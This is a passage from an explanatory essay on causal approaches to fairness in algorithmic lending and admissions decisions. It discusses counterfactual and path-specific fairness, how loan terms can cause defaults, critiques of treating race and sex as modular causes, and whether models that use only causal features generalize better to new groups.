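Suppose a student has a preparation level of 60, no coaching, and a score of 60. In the other group, the same student would have had coaching worth 10 points and a preparation level of 75, for a score of 85. To isolate the coaching path, we add the coaching but keep preparation at 60, which gives 70. Path-specific fairness compares the decisions at 60 and 70, while counterfactual fairness compares those at 60 and 85. Path-specific fairness requires less of the college, but someone has to decide which paths are acceptable, which can't be determined from the data alone.

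### When the loan terms cause the default

Outcome records can be unfair too. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest data, which reflect where the police patrol as well as who breaks the law. Loan default records have a similar problem if the lender's terms make people default.

In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object that most fairness research treats a loan decision as a simple yes or no. Lenders also choose the loan's amount, length and interest rate. Researchers often count these terms among the applicant's features, although the lender sets them.

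Their causal graph has four parts: the protected attribute S, the applicant's circumstances X, the loan terms Z and repayment Y. S can affect the terms directly or through X, and the terms can affect repayment. For numerical terms, they measure

total disparity = average of (terms the person would have received in the other group − actual terms).

*Direct disparity* is the same average with the applicant's circumstances held fixed. For each version, they also estimate how many people's outcomes would change under the counterfactual terms.

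Majumdar and colleagues applied this to four lending datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives the total effects for the German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

| Change | Loan length | Loan size | Defaulters who would repay | Repayers who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men get women's terms | −0.8 months | −243 DM | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Women get men's terms | +1.3 months | +253 DM | 2.0% | 3.5% |

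If 30 of every 100 men default, giving men the loan terms that women received would prevent 2.4 of those defaults and cause 0.7 new ones. Men's larger loans seem to have pushed some of them into default, even though giving women smaller loans looks like discrimination against women. In the data from Home Credit, another lender, 2.3% of the men who defaulted would have repaid on women's terms, and none of the men who repaid would have defaulted.

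Majumdar and colleagues then rebuilt the German data as if men had received women's terms. The bank's loss when a man defaulted fell by 19%, and the interest men could expect to pay fell by 21%. The researchers present this as a gain for both sides. However, the interest borrowers save is revenue the bank loses, and these two measures alone don't show whether that lost revenue is larger than the reduction in default losses.

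The estimates are uncertain because nobody in the data received the other terms. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the terms and repayment. This assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers gave larger loans to men who seemed ambitious and these men also took more risks. The repayment records also have selective labels. But lenders control the terms, so they can test the predictions by changing the terms for a small group of borrowers.

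If loan terms can cause default, they affect both recourse and random approval for an excluded group. In their simulated German population, Chien and colleagues treat the size and length of the loan as features that applicants must change, but a lender could offer a smaller loan instead. Random approval measures how a group repays on the particular terms offered. If a lender charges the randomly approved borrowers 200% a year and half of them default, it may wrongly conclude that the group is a bad risk at any interest rate.

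Majumdar and colleagues propose a risk score that doesn't depend on the terms a person happened to get:

R(x, s) = average over terms z of P(default | x, s, do(Z = z)).

They take the range of terms from the group that was treated better. If an excluded group has received no loans, the lender would first have to make some.

### Whether race and sex are separate causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal diagrams misrepresent what race and sex are. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the standard causal diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through choice of department, and the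 direct arrow represents discrimination.

Separating the two arrows requires *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one causal mechanism and leave the others as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption is false for social categories. They see the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics as part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. If we removed all such patterns, only a physical trait would remain, and that trait is not what discrimination is about.

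Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to religion. Suppose a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sunday. Under modularity, if all Catholics started attending Saturday services at a temple instead, Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. They call such relations *constitutive*, and suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category, which people could use to debate which practices are wrong.

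One reply is to study how decision-makers *perceive* race or sex. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that researchers can change the name on a job application without changing anybody's race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains why this may not avoid the problem. If names partly constitute race, a model that treats race and names as separate causes still rests on a false assumption. The same could be true of the education and work history on a CV.

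Another reply uses a different type of counterfactual, called *backtracking*, which leaves every causal mechanism intact and explains the change by a difference in background conditions. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses it to define discrimination without assuming modularity.

I think the simplest reply is that most of the causal claims involved in choosing between recourse and random approval are about debt, savings and loan terms.

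A lender can find out whether lower debt helps newcomers repay without working out who they would have been if born in the town. The objection is more serious for counterfactual fairness and the individual criterion for fair recourse, because both depend on hypothetically changing a person's group.

### Assumptions that data can't check

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations of a causal model is a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. For example, we must decide whether an applicant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood or had the same job if they had been of another race. The choice can change whether we judge the same decision to be fair.

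A lender that avoids causal models still makes causal assumptions, though. If it gives newcomers savings, it is assuming that it is in the first town. Writing that assumption down at least lets other people challenge it.

Some causal claims are also much easier to test than others. A randomised trial can show whether paying off debt makes a group of borrowers more likely to repay on average, but no trial can show what a particular applicant would have earned as a member of another race. Matching measures to features mostly requires claims about average effects, while counterfactual fairness requires claims about what would have been true of a particular person. An average effect can still hide harm to some people, as in the Missouri trial of credit-building loans.

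### When causal criteria harm the people they protect

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that when decisions satisfy causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone in a broad class of decision-makers would prefer. In the college example, this class consists of people who want more graduates and have a neutral or positive view of diversity.

One of the definitions, *counterfactual equalised odds*, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The decision-makers all want the best-qualified applicants within each race, however much weight they give to diversity, so an efficient policy has one cut-off per race. With two races, the number of places and the requirement of equal rates among those who would graduate together fix both cut-offs. The rates among those who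 would not graduate can then be equal only by coincidence.

Counterfactual fairness gives a more extreme result. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could satisfy it only by admitting everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. Consider the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance among the people the applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. So if the applicant could have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same chance. Everyone in the applicant's own group must then have that chance too, because the people they might have been in the other group all have it.

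This would make a lender decide every application by lottery, not just 1% of its rejections. But the proof doesn't apply if changing someone's race would shift their score by a fixed amount, because the college can then use two cut-offs that far apart. The car insurance example works because it has such a fixed shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues think exact shifts like this are rare in practice.

Their theorem assumes policies are judged only by their results, so it doesn't cover decision-makers who believe that race should never influence a decision, whatever the consequences. The proof for the causal version of equalised odds also works for the ordinary version, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions.

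Nilforoshan and colleagues don't conclude that fairness can do without causal reasoning. They suggest choosing the policy d that maximises

E[d(X) × u(X)], where u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the underrepresented group).

Here λ is the value placed on diversity, and the college has a limited number of places. A lender could replace the first term with expected profit and the second with the value of lending to an excluded group. It would still need to know how often the group would repay if approved, which it cannot observe because of selective labels.

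### Whether to use only causal features

Causal relationships should stay the same when circumstances change, so a model that uses only causes ought to work better on new groups of people. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Each dataset came from several populations, or *domains*, so a model could be trained on some and tested on others. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups.

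For each task, they used published research to select features that almost certainly cause the outcome. They also made a longer list of *arguably causal* features, which included plausible causes and features that might be both cause and effect. They then trained about 42,000 models.

Allowing for statistical error, models with all the features were the most accurate in every task, on the original domains and on new ones. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the strictly causal features came last. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the strictly causal models often did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. That isn't surprising, since so few features qualified (only 4 of 23 for predicting income, for instance). Adding known *effects* of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy on new domains in all five tasks that had such features.

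Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tests didn't meet the theory's conditions. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, they found that many of the supposedly causal features, such as race in the income task, had the least stable relationship with the outcome. Either those features weren't causes, or unmeasured factors were distorting the relationship. Many non-causal features had an almost perfectly stable relationship with the outcome.

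To show when causes do help, they generated data from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in the training data. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won. When s changed to −1, which reversed the relationship between r and the outcome, the model that used only x won. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in a hypothetical example about lung cancer.

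The reply explains the results, but they remain just as relevant to a lender. Nastl and Hardt chose their causal features carefully, with advice from a medical practitioner on some tasks, and a lender with hundreds of features is unlikely to choose better. They acknowledge that their findings don't contradict the theory, but argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these.

However, their tests don't cover the case that matters most for recourse, because the people in their datasets weren't trying to change a model's decision. When people game a feature, its link with repayment can weaken, much as it does when Machlanski and colleagues change s. The benchmark supports using all the features when people don't respond to the model, but it is weak evidence about what happens when they do.

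### Using causal knowledge with a few outcomes

A lender can also use a small number of new outcomes to choose between models. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study the case where someone has plenty of data from one population and a little from another. Partial causal knowledge narrows the choice to a short list of feature sets that might work in both. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom is known to differ between the populations, but nobody knows whether the other does. The two feature sets on the list are therefore the causes alone and the causes plus the uncertain symptom.

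They prove, for linear regression, that the new data can reliably identify the best entry if its error is lower than the others' by at least about

log(number of entries) ÷ (number of new outcomes).

Below that scale, no method can reliably tell the entries apart. With enough data from the first population and favourable conditions, the number of new outcomes needed grows with the number of features, d, instead of with d ÷ ε, where ε is the error we accept. For 20 features and an ε of 0.05, d is 20 and d ÷ ε is 400, although the actual number of outcomes needed also depends on constants that the theory doesn't specify.

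An excluded group could be the second population, and a few dozen random approvals could supply the new outcomes. Causal knowledge would then reduce the number of random approvals needed, but not eliminate them. But the theorem requires that the two populations' features not differ too much, so it may not apply to some excluded groups.

### Features for prediction and features for advice

The diabetes task shows why a feature can be good for prediction and useless as advice.

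| Feature | Relation to diabetes | As advice |
|---|---|---|
| Having smoked in the past | Cause | Too late to change |
| Obesity | Cause, and possibly an effect of treatment | Losing weight may help |
| High blood pressure | Effect | Treating it doesn't remove the diabetes |
| Health insurance | Effect, because treatment is expensive | Cancelling it would be harmful |

A model could reasonably predict a lower risk of diabetes for people without insurance. Software that searched this model for the easiest way to lower someone's predicted risk might then tell them to cancel their insurance. The mistake would be using a reasonable prediction as a recommendation.

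A lender can make the same distinction by using every helpful feature to predict repayment but recommending changes only to those that affect repayment. If the model gives a lot of weight to other features, though, someone could pay off their debts as recommended and still fall short of approval. A recourse guarantee solves that problem for the applicant, and it is a reasonable risk for the lender if a trial has shown that the recommended change makes people more likely to repay.

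Separating the two uses doesn't stop applicants from gaming the prediction. The reasons that US lenders must give for a refusal come from the predictive model, and an applicant who reads "no retirement account" may well open one, even if the lender's advice was to pay off debt. The lender could drop non-causal features that are easy to fake and keep those that are hard to change, such as length of employment. It would lose some accuracy, but less than if it used only causes.
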